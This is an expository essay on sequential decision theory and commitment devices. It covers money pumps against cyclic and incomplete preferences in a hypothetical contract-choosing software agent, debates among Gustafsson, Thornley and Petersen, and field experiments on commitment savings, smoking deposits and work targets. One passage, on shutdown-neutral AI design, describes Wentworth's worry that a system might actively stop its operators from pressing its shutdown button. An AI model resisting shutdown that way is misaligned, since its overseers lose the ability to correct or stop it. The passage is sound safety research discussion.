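Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to find out which of these types people belong to. They recorded how 50 students at the University of York chose in 12 decision trees, and how much they would pay to play each one. They didn't ask the students about their plans, because subjects have no incentive to report a non-binding plan honestly, and a binding plan would turn the task into one of precommitment.

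Some of the trees had the same structure as the Allais game with the side offer. In one, subjects could take a lottery with a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1, or continue. Continuing gave them a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Among subjects with the relevant preferences, a naive one would continue and then take the £30, a resolute one would continue and then gamble on the £50, and a sophisticated one would take the lottery at the start. Other trees offered similar prospects in a single choice, which helped to reveal the subjects' underlying preferences.

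Subjects worked in groups of five and had 15 minutes to practise and bid on each set of four trees. Each subject provided 12 bids and 12 sets of choices. At the end, one tree was drawn at random for an auction, in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received whatever they had won in that tree. Hey and Lotito's model allows for random errors and violations of independence. They fitted it to each subject's data three times, assuming in turn that the subject was naive, resolute and sophisticated, and assigned the subject the type that fitted best.

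| Best-fitting type | All 50 subjects | 28 subjects who clearly departed from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The group of 28 is more informative, because the three types do not differ for someone who satisfies expected utility theory. Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many resolute subjects and so few sophisticated ones. They suggested that the long practice periods had given people time to work out a strategy and see the advantage of keeping to it.

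The evidence that separates naive from resolute subjects is fairly thin. In the model, both types value a tree in the same way, because a naive person expects to follow the best plan and a resolute person will. The model therefore predicts the same bids from both types, and different choices in only six of the 12 trees. Those choices are noisy. Hey and Lotito note that people in experiments change their answer to a repeated question roughly 25–35% of the time. The choices also don't show whether a resolute subject overrode a preference for the certain £30 or, like Machina's player, had no such preference by then.

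Other experiments have given different results. Etchart-Vincent read the studies available in 2002 as evidence that people mostly respect separability and systematically break their plans, which would make resolute choice rare. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione later asked subjects to decide twice how to allocate a sum of money, with a chance event in between. They classified most subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and rather few as naive or myopic. Half of Hey and Lotito's subjects had looked naive, so how often people keep to a plan may depend heavily on the task.

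## What a binding device changes in a decision problem

An agent that cannot rely on its own resolve can arrange for something else to hold it to its plan. Strotz described two ways of doing this. People can commit their future actions irrevocably, or they can set up a penalty for departing from the plan. In a decision tree, the first method removes a later branch, while the second keeps the branch but makes its outcome worse.

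The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between force and external incentives. A worker who signs up for automatic retirement contributions can still withdraw and spend the money, but a charge for withdrawals gives them less reason to. Odysseus used force. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors into danger, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free.

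A device also adds a branch to the decision tree, because the agent has to choose to use it. In Peter Hammond's example of the addictive drug, a person can abstain, or can start and later choose between stopping and continuing. Suppose a clinic offers to supply the drug for a month and can guarantee that the person will get no more after that. This adds a third initial option, which leads only to stopping in time. A sophisticated person, who would otherwise abstain, takes it and gets the outcome that previously required resolve. The two original options remain, so a naive person who sees no need for the clinic will still become addicted.

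An agent with stable, coherent preferences would gain nothing from losing later branches. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, sets out the standard way to value a menu, which is a set of options from which the agent will choose later. The menu *M* is worth as much as its best option:

*W*(*M*) = max<sub>*x* ∈ *M*</sub> *u*(*x*).

Adding an option therefore never lowers a menu's value, so an agent that wants a smaller menu departs from the standard model. The present-biased agent wants a smaller menu because it expects to choose something other than what it now considers best. The hosting agent departs further from the model because its preferences are cyclic. No function *u* can represent them, so a menu of A, B and C has no best option to determine its value.

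### Odysseus with and without a rope

The constraint account of resolute choice, which Gustafsson traces to Strotz and Hammond, treats a plan as if it were itself a binding device. On this account, if the hosting agent began the upfront pump with a plan to refuse all three offers, it would become unable to accept the second and third, and the company would keep A for free.

Gustafsson objects that the constraint account is an implausible view of what people can do. Someone who has made a plan can still depart from it, even if they never will. A guest who is certain to decline a second drink could still order one, unless the bar is closed. A software agent could come closer to the constraint account if its scaffold disabled departures from any plan the agent recorded, but then the scaffold would be binding the agent.

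His other objection, which he also makes to revising preferences, would apply even if plans did bind. Adopting a plan that removes the agent's ability to accept later offers would be an extra option at the first offer, and the upfront pump has no such option. Similarly, a rope gives Odysseus an extra option, since he can then sail past the Sirens either tied or untied. With the rope he faces a different decision problem, and solving it does not tell him what to do without the rope.

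Even if a binding device is usually available, a money-pump argument requires only one situation where the agent has none or, as Gustafsson adds, where the device costs more than the agent will pay.

A company that only wants to protect its money can often add the missing option itself, but how much that helps depends on the terms.

### Three locks for the hosting agent

A lock on A is a device that prevents the agent from replacing contract A. The three worked examples below are new, not taken from Strotz or Gustafsson. They build on the upfront pump, where the broker offers A for a $1 fee, then B, then C. A sophisticated agent that refuses the first offer will accept the second.

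Suppose someone offers the agent a free lock on A alongside the broker's first offer. The agent can pay the dollar and get A-minus, refuse without the lock and get B, or take the lock and keep A. It prefers A to both A-minus and B, so it takes the lock, and the company keeps its contract for $10. The agent's preferences are still cyclic, but none of the three options leads to C, so the cycle does not affect this choice.

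The timing of the lock matters. If the lock first became available at the second offer, the agent would have to choose between accepting B, refusing and ending with C, and locking in A. Each option loses to one of the others, so the agent would have no best option. If the lock first became available at the third offer, the agent would decline it and take C.

Now suppose the lock at the first offer costs $0.50. The agent prefers A for $10.50 to A-minus for $11, and prefers both to B, so it buys the lock. This saves the company 50 cents compared with paying the broker. But the company could have kept A for $10 if the agent had refused every offer, so it still loses 50 cents unnecessarily. The lock's seller has created a smaller money pump by adding the lock to the broker's offers.

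The most the seller can charge depends on whether the broker's $1 offer is open.

| Price of the lock | Broker's $1 offer | Agent's choice | Company's total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Open | Takes the lock | $10.00 |
| $0.50 | Open | Buys the lock | $10.50 |
| $1.50 | Open | Pays the broker | $11.00 |
| $1.50 | Withdrawn | Buys the lock | $11.50 |

While the broker's offer is open, the agent won't buy a lock that costs more than $1, so the original pump still works, as Gustafsson's point about costly constraints implies. Without that offer, the agent expects to end up with B unless it buys the lock. It would pay any price below $10 for the lock, because A would still be cheaper and faster than B. In the ruinous version of the pump, where the broker first asks for $1,000,000.02, the agent would buy a lock for $999,999.

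**A lock that the agent can exchange.** Finally, suppose the agent has a free lock on A, but the seller also issues locks on B and C and charges one cent to exchange one lock for another. Each lock gives the company the named contract and prevents any replacement except through the seller. The agent ranks the locks by the contracts they secure, so it prefers a lock on A to one on B, a lock on B to one on C, and a lock on C to one on A. If it chooses myopically, it will exchange its lock on A for one on C, then that lock for one on B, and then that lock for one on A. It then has the lock it started with, and the company is three cents poorer.

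Foresight would not protect the agent if the seller copied the broker. The seller could first offer to make the lock on A permanent for $1, then to replace it with a permanent lock on B for a cent, and finally with a permanent lock on C for a cent. Accepting any offer would again end the sequence, and refusing all three would leave the agent with its existing lock on A. These offers have the same structure as the upfront pump, so the agent pays the dollar and the company ends up paying $11 for A, just as it would have without a lock.

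To prevent this, the original lock must also rule out exchanges. In the *Odyssey* passage that opens Strotz's paper, Odysseus takes a similar precaution by telling his crew to tighten his bonds if he begs for release. But the choice of contract matters more once the lock is permanent.

### Choosing what to lock in

An agent with changing preferences knows which plan it wants to lock in. The retirement saver and Hammond's potential addict each start out ranking one plan first, so they can tell which later branch to remove.

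Strotz doubted that the earlier ranking has any special authority. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income from an estate, then dies within the year and is succeeded by the next. The current head of the family could tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, but it is unclear why his wishes should override his successor's. Strotz also noted that precommitment can serve immediate pleasures, as when people go into debt to pay for them. In practice, he suggested trusting people's own decisions about future dates as long as none is close, for example by letting them plan their saving from a couple of years ahead. Deciding early would not help the hosting agent, because its preferences are as cyclic a year before the offers as on the day.

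Brian Hedden has defended agents that fall into money pumps by comparing them to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose what is best for themselves and reach a result both like less than one they could have reached together. If rational players can do this, perhaps a rational agent's earlier and later selves can too. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma requires the players to have different preferences, whereas the pumped agent's preferences stay the same.

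His reply also suggests why locks work better for preferences that change over time than for cyclic preferences. The saver's lock settles a conflict between an earlier ranking and a later one. The hosting agent has no second ranking to overrule, and its cyclic preferences place every lock above one alternative and below another.

Suppose the agent can have a permanent lock on any one of the three contracts for free. Its preferences do not determine which lock to take, so its choice may depend on the order of the offers. Say it first chooses between two of the locks, then between the one it picked and the third.

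| First choice | Remaining lock | Myopic agent ends with | Sophisticated agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C | C | B |
| B or C | A | A | C |
| A or C | B | B | A |

The myopic agent always ends with the contract offered last, because it prefers that contract to the one it chose first. The sophisticated agent looks ahead. When C comes last, for example, it sees that choosing A first would lead to C, while choosing B first would let it keep B. It prefers B to C, so it starts with B. Whoever sets the order can make either agent end with any of the three contracts.

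An outside party could choose the lock instead. If the company wants only to spend as little as possible, it should lock in A. That goal gives the company a reason the agent lacks to choose that lock over the others, and the lock implements the company's plan.

The company would also need to block the unwanted replacements, because no monetary penalty would stop the hosting agent from taking C at the third offer. C loses to A on price but wins on speed and reliability, and a higher price would not change that. Another agent with cyclic preferences might be more sensitive to cost. A penalty can also work on the present-biased agent, which on day 1 takes an immediate 60 over a later payment that it values at 50. Any immediate penalty above 10 for taking the 60 makes this agent wait, so it never has to pay the penalty. Whoever sets a penalty therefore needs to know how much the agent would pay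 for the option the penalty is meant to deter.

### When a better offer may turn up

In the examples so far, the agent has known every offer in advance. Strotz thought that people precommit less often than one would expect because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. The same uncertainty makes them willing to pay to keep their options open. Devices can also have costs. Strotz took his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

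Strotz gave no formula for deciding when to bind, but his reasoning suggests a simple test for a lock that blocks every replacement, good or bad. The operator, here the company, should bind its agent if

*qL* > *pG* + *k*,

where *q* is the chance that someone will exploit the unbound agent, *L* is the resulting loss, *p* is the chance that a better offer will turn up, *G* is the gain from accepting it, and *k* is the cost of the lock. The left side is the expected loss that the lock prevents. The right side is the expected gain that the company gives up, plus the price of the lock. In the example of the 50-cent lock, the agent is certain to lose $1 without it and no better offer is coming. The test therefore compares $1 with $0.50 and favours buying.

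For a less certain case, suppose the company sees a 10% chance of exploitation and expects that it would then lose $40, since a broker can repeat a pump many times. It also sees a 5% chance of a better contract worth an extra $30, and the lock costs $0.50. The expected loss from exploitation is $4. Binding the agent would cost $2, from $1.50 in lost expected gains and $0.50 for the lock, so the company should bind it. If the chance of a better contract were 15%, binding would cost $5 and the company should leave the agent free. The break-even chance is just under 12%.

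This assumes that an unbound agent would accept the better contract, which the hosting agent might not do. Suppose a contract is as fast as A, has the top rating for reliability, and costs one cent more. The company would probably want it, but the agent's rule treats it as tied with A because it is better on reliability and worse on price. If the agent would accept only half of such offers, binding it loses the company only half as much in missed offers. With a 15% chance of a better contract, the cost of binding falls from $5 to $2.75, and the company should buy the lock after all.

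An existing offer can also become the better one if the company's needs change. For instance, if the company starts taking payments through its website, reliability may become much more valuable to it. B could then be a better choice than A even though neither contract has changed, and a permanent lock on A would prevent the company from switching.

The test also requires someone to estimate *L* and *G*, and the hosting agent cannot do this from its own preferences. Its rule ignores margins, and no set of scores could supply margins that fit its choices. If each contract had a score *u*, the gains from replacing A with C, C with B, and B with A would satisfy

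[*u*(C) − *u*(A)] + [*u*(B) − *u*(C)] + [*u*(A) − *u*(B)] = 0.

The agent prefers the new contract in each of these replacements, so all three gains would have to be positive and could not add up to zero. If the agent applied the test anyway, it could count the trades in a money pump both as exploitation and as a series of better offers.

The company can apply the test if it can score contracts consistently, for example by their dollar value to the business minus their price. It could also make that score the agent's new selection rule, which would remove the cycle. A lock would still be useful if the company could not change the agent's rule or did not trust the agent to apply the new one.

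## Remembering refused options

A permanent lock blocks every replacement, including those the company would want. A record of the options the agent has refused can restrict the agent more selectively. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposed a rule that uses such a record: an agent should never settle on an option it ranks below one it turned down earlier.

Thornley was thinking of incomplete preferences. Completeness is a natural axiom to doubt, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

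### A pump that works through a gap

The version of the hosting agent described earlier prefers one contract to another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It has no preference between A and B, and adding a $1 fee to A does not create one.

Philosophers often use small changes like this fee to argue that preferences can have gaps. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify three versions of the argument and conclude that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice. The broker's scheme tests whether a gap becomes a problem once an agent makes several choices in sequence.

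The company starts with A. The broker offers to swap it for B and, if the agent accepts, offers A back for a $1 fee. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both, and the company would end up paying $11 for a contract it already had for $10. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, this happens a quarter of the time.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and classifies it as non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it. The agent could just as well stop at B, and the broker would then have traded B for A, which he may not want to do.

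Under Thornley's rule, the agent can still swap A for B, but it can no longer swap B for A-minus, because it has turned down A and prefers A to A-minus.

### The rule as a procedure

Thornley's rule fits in a sentence, but a developer would have to settle some details. The following procedure is one way to do so:

1. List the options on offer, including keeping the current contract.
2. Compare each option with every entry in the log, and strike out any option that the agent ranks below an entry.
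3. Choose among the remaining options as usual. If none remain, keep the current contract.
4. Add each option passed over to the log, with its full terms.

In the example, the log is empty at the first offer. When the agent takes B, it records A with its price and ratings. At the second offer, it finds that A-minus costs a dollar more than the A in the log and is otherwise the same, so it rejects A-minus and keeps B. The entry has to include the price because the agent could not tell from the name "contract A" alone that the deal had become worse.

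The rule never makes this agent choose an option when it prefers another available one. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and the rule excludes X because the agent once refused Z, which it prefers to X. The agent's preferences are transitive, so it also prefers Z to Y, and the rule excludes Y as well. The log therefore affects only choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

The log has to be part of the agent's external state. If a new session starts without the file, or a summary of the conversation omits the entry for A, the agent sees only a choice between B and A-minus. It has no preference between them, so the money pump works again.

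Keeping entries forever also causes problems. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B, and then every provider unexpectedly raises its price by $2. A at $12 compares with B at $22 much as it did before, but the log rules out A at $12 because the agent once refused A at $10. A better policy is to clear entries only when the agent learns something unexpected, such as the general price rise. Clearing an entry whenever its offer is no longer available would reopen the pump, because the free version of A also disappears when the agent accepts B from the broker.

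### The upfront pump

The rule can also protect the original hosting agent, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can do so in the upfront pump, where the offers end as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | Already in the log | Struck out | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep A | Nothing | Nothing | Refuse |
| 2. Replace A with B | A-minus | B | Refuse |
| 3. Replace A with C | A-minus and B | C | Keep A |

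The agent strikes out B because it refused A-minus, which it prefers to B. It then strikes out C because it refused B. The company keeps A for $10.

The log is empty at the first offer, so the rule does not forbid paying the dollar. A sophisticated agent refuses only because it predicts that it will follow the rule later and end up with A. If it predicted that it would lose or ignore the log, it would expect to end up with B, so it would pay.

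At the third offer, the agent keeps A although it prefers C. The earlier guarantee fails because the agent's preferences are not transitive. It prefers B to C and C to A, but not B to A. The rule therefore saves the dollar by making the agent act against a preference, which is the form of resolute choice Gustafsson considers irrational.

The result also depends on which options the log records. The agent refused B only because the rule forbade it. If the log recorded only the options that the agent was free to take, it would contain just A-minus at the third offer. The agent would then take C, since it prefers C to both A and A-minus. The company would still pay no fee, but its contract would cost $30 instead of $10.

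Cyclic preferences can also leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose the agent chooses myopically and holds A, and the broker offers to swap A for C, then C for B. The agent takes C and records A as refused. It then refuses B because it ranks B below A, and records B as refused too. If the broker offers B again, the rule forbids both options, B because the agent ranks it below A, and C because the agent ranks it below B.

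In the procedure above, the agent then keeps C. If it went back to its ordinary preferences, it would accept B. The broker could then offer A-minus for B, and the rule would again strike out both options, because the agent ranks both below A. The agent would again use its ordinary preferences, take A-minus and lose the dollar. With cyclic preferences, whether the agent loses money therefore depends on what it does when the rule strikes out every option, as well as on the rule itself.

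### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson uses the pump that an agent can escape by stopping at B to ask where an agent goes wrong if it trades A for B and then B for A-minus. On his view, the second trade is not irrational, because A is no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A-minus. So the mistake must be the first trade, when the agent could still have kept A. His case for completeness does not rest on this pump.

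Gustafsson then argues that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later. So if the first trade is irrational when the agent goes on to take A-minus, it is also irrational when the agent stops at B. In 2016 he held that stopping at B would make the first trade permissible, but this argument has led him to reject that view.

The agent should therefore take precautions by avoiding any branch that could leave it with something worse than it can have now, unless the branch could also lead to something it prefers. This would protect the agent from the previous scheme, since it would refuse to trade A for B. But Gustafsson built another sequence, the Precaution Money Pump, that exploits agents who follow this rule. In the hosting version, accepting an offer again ends the sequence, and an agent that refuses all four offers keeps A for $10.

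| Offer | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A for $11 | Accept | Refuse |
| 2. A for $12 | Either | Refuse |
| 3. B for $20 | Accept | Either |
| 4. B for $21 | Either | Refuse |

Without the log, the agent might choose either option at the fourth offer, since it has no preference between B for $21 and A for $10. Refusing B for $20 at the third offer therefore risks paying a dollar more for B, with no chance of anything the agent prefers to B for $20, so the agent accepts as a precaution. At the second offer, it therefore chooses between A for $12 and B for $20, and again it might choose either. Refusing A for $11 at the first offer thus risks paying $12 for A, and the only other possible result is B for $20, which the agent does not prefer to A for $11. So it pays $11 for A at the start.

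With the log, refusing A for $11 rules out A for $12, and refusing B for $20 rules out B for $21. An agent that refuses the first offer can now end only with B for $20 or A for $10. It ranks neither below A for $11, and it prefers A for $10 to A for $11, so by the same precautionary reasoning it should refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so more than one axiom is at stake. Gustafsson had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete.

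### Whether a past refusal gives a reason

In a forum exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson replied that the rule was not new. He identified it with what his book calls the Conservative Approach, a version of resolute choice on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. The two rules allow the same choices in the money pumps for incomplete preferences, but at the end of the upfront money pump only the Conservative Approach allows the agent to take C.

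Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, and that the approach never tells an agent to act against a preference. He objects that the agent has no reason to follow it. Suppose the agent plans to refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump and keep A. When it made the plan, it did not prefer A for $10 to B for $21. It presumably ruled out B for $21 only because it could still get B for $20. By the fourth offer, B for $20 is no longer available, so the agent no longer has that reason to refuse B for $21.

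Gustafsson told Thornley he accepted that agents could remember what they had refused, but doubted that the memory should matter to them, since nothing still available is better than the option the rule excludes. Better memory would therefore not answer this objection. The disagreement is again about decision-tree separability.

Thornley, however, was contesting the existence of "coherence theorems", which writers on AI safety often cite. These supposedly show that an agent will pursue strategies worse than others available to it unless it acts as if maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments do not count as theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions, including one that Thornley thinks is probably false. Thornley also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that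 sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

If an agent can avoid the loss by keeping a log of the options it has refused, the threat of loss does not show that it will complete its preferences. Gustafsson replies that this threat alone cannot justify keeping the log either, because completing the preferences would also prevent the loss. He also sees no reason why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. His first point seems right, but it still leaves both remedies open to the company and does not show that the agent must end up with complete preferences.

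Gustafsson points out that an agent can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options, just as a calculator does not store every sum. A short formula for scoring contracts would be enough, but it would have to include a dollar value for each point of reliability. If the company has never decided on that value, the agent would have to invent one, whereas the log works without it.

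### Gains that the log misses

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent that keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it already has, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with such preferences. He retracted this in *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post with David Lorell, and wrote that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available to the agent.

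Gaps can be costly even with a log, as a hosting example shows. The company again starts with A for $10, and the broker offers B in its place. If the agent accepts, the broker will next offer A for $9. An agent that tosses a coin at each offer has a 50% chance of keeping A for $10, a 25% chance of ending with B, and a 25% chance of getting A for $9.

The agent could instead always accept the first offer, then take the cheaper A three times out of four. It would still end with B 25% of the time, but the rest of the time it would get A for $9. By its own preferences this policy is better, because the only change is that A never costs $10. The log does not lead the agent to this policy, because the agent can refuse B at the start and keep A without breaking a rule, since it does not rank A below B.

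To avoid missing the discount, the agent has to look ahead. If it knows both offers, it can see that keeping A for $10 is worse than getting A for $9, and discard the first plan. It can then choose freely between ending with B and ending with A for $9. Completing its preferences would bring no further improvement of this kind.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given what is still available, and rejects any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule and knows the decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof requires that the agent's strict preferences form no cycle, so it does not cover the original hosting agent.

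With chance events, the result still holds for a naive agent if the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also proves a version without this restriction for agents that reason backwards. When several later choices are acceptable, these agents solve the problem once for each choice and adopt the best solution, rather than taking Gustafsson's precautions.

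### Whether the gaps fill in over time

Petersen asked whether such a rule would gradually give the agent complete preferences. The answer matters for Thornley's proposal to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down, which relies on the systems having no preference between certain outcomes. If every choice filled a gap in the system's preferences, it might eventually develop a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button.

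Petersen, writing with Eric Chen, argues that choosing an option does not mean preferring it. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water may pick the hay at random and set off towards it. An observer can then predict where the mule will end up, but it could equally have chosen the water.

Wentworth replied to Petersen that this makes the completion happen all at once, at the start. Once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. For shutdown, Wentworth cared about what the system would do. He feared that if it happened to choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, it would actively stop its operators from changing that outcome.

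The hosting log shows that both are partly right. After swapping A for B, the agent always refuses A for $11, just as it would if it preferred B. But it can still return to A for $10, because it ranks nothing in the log above that contract. The refusal limits what the agent will pay for A, but the agent still doesn't rank A against B.

As the log grows, it can set a maximum price for each contract. If prices stay close to their original levels, the agent will pay no more for A, B or C than the lowest price at which it has refused that contract. It can still choose among contracts within these limits as freely as before. Petersen's results for agents that meet unforeseen offers have a similar form. The rule fills in no gaps unless new outcomes become available. It may then fill in some, but if preference and comparability are both transitive, the agent can still arbitrarily choose at least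 one option from each group of mutually comparable options.

An observer can sometimes detect the remaining gaps. Suppose each offer comes as a surprise, so the agent treats every contract it accepts as final. It swaps A for B at $20, swaps back to A at $10, and then refuses B at $19. The rule permits all three choices. An agent with stable, complete preferences would make the first two swaps only if it were indifferent between A and B at those prices, and it would then have to accept B at $19. If the agent had known all the offers in advance, the same choices would be weaker evidence, because it might have planned from the start to end up with A.

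Following the rule therefore amounts to partly completing one's preferences. It settles only the choices that the log's current entries bear on. If someone deleted the entry for A, the hosting agent might again accept A for $11, whereas an agent that had come to prefer B would still refuse.

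## Commitment devices and Ulysses contracts in people

The hosting agent's log protects it because the example assumes that the agent will follow the log. People who want to bind themselves must choose their own device, and they may choose one that is too weak or regret one that is too strong. Economists have tested several such devices in field experiments. Psychiatric patients can ask other people to hold them to an earlier decision during a future illness.

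### From Seneca to Elster

People used commitment devices long before anyone had a theory of them. Seneca praised Julius Caesar for burning letters sent to his defeated rival Pompey by men who had sided with Pompey or stayed neutral. Caesar preferred not to read them in case they made him angry. Seneca also mentioned people who could not hold their drink and told their servants to take them home from parties, and others who ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill.

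The modern theory has two sources, both from the mid-1950s. Strotz wrote about people who expect to abandon their own plans and commit themselves by changing what they can or will do later. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) dealt with commitments that work by changing what an opponent expects. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army shows the enemy that his troops cannot retreat, which makes his threat to stand and fight believable. In the 1970s Schelling joined a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and began applying his ideas to self-control, treating a person's inner struggle as a contest between two selves.

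In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster argued that people who know they are weak-willed can achieve rationality indirectly, by precommitting. He applied the same idea to politics. For example, an electorate that sets up an independent central bank protects itself from its impulse to meddle with interest rates. Elster partly withdrew this application in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because he had come to think that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities, rather than themselves.

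Some commitment devices that people use remove an option, as a locked savings account does, and others put a price on it, as a forfeitable deposit does. A Ulysses contract gives someone else the authority to refuse the person's later requests, as Odysseus did with his crew.

### A savings account with a lock

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, describes a savings account that the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, began offering some of its clients in 2003. Each client chose either a date or a target balance, and the bank held the money until the client reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but nobody used them in the first six months.

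The experiment randomly assigned clients to three groups. Bank staff visited one group to offer the locked account, visited another to encourage saving in ordinary accounts, and did not visit the control group. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened a locked account. After a year, bank savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, or roughly 80% of what clients had held at the start. The difference had been 235 pesos after six months, so the effect did not fade once the account was no longer new.

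The estimate is imprecise, however, and some of the gain may be due to the visit. The average difference between clients assigned to the locked account and those whom staff only encouraged to save was not statistically significant, although the clients assigned to the locked account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

Half of the locked accounts never received a deposit after the opening 100 pesos. The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits. Clients could arrange automatic transfers into the account, but only two of the 202 did.

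Clients' choices when the locks expired are some evidence of whether they regretted them. In the first year, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen, and the owners of 109 left the savings in place. Another six clients reached a target balance, and all of them moved the money into a new locked account. Since half of all the accounts held only 100 pesos, many of these decisions probably involved very little money. But some balances had reached 10,000 pesos, and their owners gave up the bank's higher interest on time deposits.

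Ashraf and colleagues also looked for signs of present bias. Before offering the locked account, they asked clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, then between similar sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient in the first choice and patient in the second were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open a locked account. The difference for men was small and statistically insignificant.

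People may want a lock on their savings to keep money from spouses and relatives, as well as to counter their own present bias. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer of a commitment account led married women with little bargaining power to spend 1,457 pesos more on durable goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some of these women may have been binding their husbands rather than themselves, much as Elster came to believe that the framers of constitutions bind others. However, Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, which counts against household conflict as the whole explanation.

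### A deposit against smoking

The same bank later tested a device that put money at stake. Smokers who signed a contract paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) report that 83 (11%) of the 781 smokers offered the contract signed it. Those who signed deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would otherwise have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

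Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. Those who passed had 1,080 pesos at stake on average, compared with 277 for those who failed. Larger deposits may have helped people quit, but people who were already succeeding may also have been more willing to keep paying in.

The bank tested smokers again a year after the offer, with only a day or two of warning. By then it had returned or given away all the deposits, so nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on assumptions about people who did not take the test. That is a large effect relative to the control group's pass rate of about 9% to 15%.

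The contract itself may not have caused all of this. In the largest wave of the experiment, the bank offered the contract to 515 smokers, and 49 signed. If everyone who missed the later test counts as a smoker, about 59 of the 515 passed, whereas 44 would have passed at the control group's rate. Only nine of the 59 had signed a contract. Even if none of those nine would have quit without it, the contracts explain only nine of the 15 extra passes. The rest must be due to chance or to some effect on people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that just knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. They also disclose that two of them had roles at stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts.

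Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, also tested whether effects last by paying workers at a Fortune 500 company to use its gym. Attendance rose sharply but mostly fell back when the payments stopped. Some workers were then offered the chance to stake their own money on continuing to attend, and in that group the increase was still detectable several years later.

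### Targets at work

A worker paid at the end of the week puts in the effort now and gets the reward later, so present bias should make them work less than they had planned. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, tested this over 13 months with data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The standard contract paid 0.03 rupees for each field a worker typed accurately. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the standard rate if they reached it, and half that rate on everything they had typed if they fell short.

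For example, someone who types 5,300 fields earns 159 rupees under the standard contract. With a target of 5,000 they earn the same, and with a target of 6,000 they earn only 79.50. A target can never raise a worker's pay for a given amount of work, so it is useful only as an incentive to work harder. Workers nevertheless chose one 36% of the time. Their output rose by about 6% as a result, an increase that would otherwise have required an 18% rise in the piece rate.

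Other findings point to present bias as the reason. Output was 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week, and workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49% more likely to choose targets. This link grew stronger with experience, and after two months workers with large payday effects were 20 percentage points more likely to choose targets than those with small ones. Unlike the smokers, who chose once and waited six months for the result, these workers could try a target and decide differently next time.

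Kaur and colleagues found that workers were no keener to set a target the evening before than in the morning just before work. This was unexpected, because a present-biased worker should be keener in the evening, when the effort is further away. They suggest that in the evening workers were still unsure about their commute and the speed of the office network, either of which could make them miss a target. When this uncertainty was low, workers were more likely to choose targets in the evening than in the morning.

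### Contracts that are too weak

Strotz's penalty works only if it is large enough, and people may misjudge how large it has to be. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) describes an experiment in which a different Philippine bank offered half of 913 people an account that required regular deposits. Clients chose in advance how much they would pay to charity if they missed too many. The bank offered a quarter of the 913 a locked account like Green Bank's, and the rest formed a control group. Everyone received an ordinary savings account containing 100 pesos.

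| | Regular deposits | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in savings over the control group | 585 pesos | 148 pesos |
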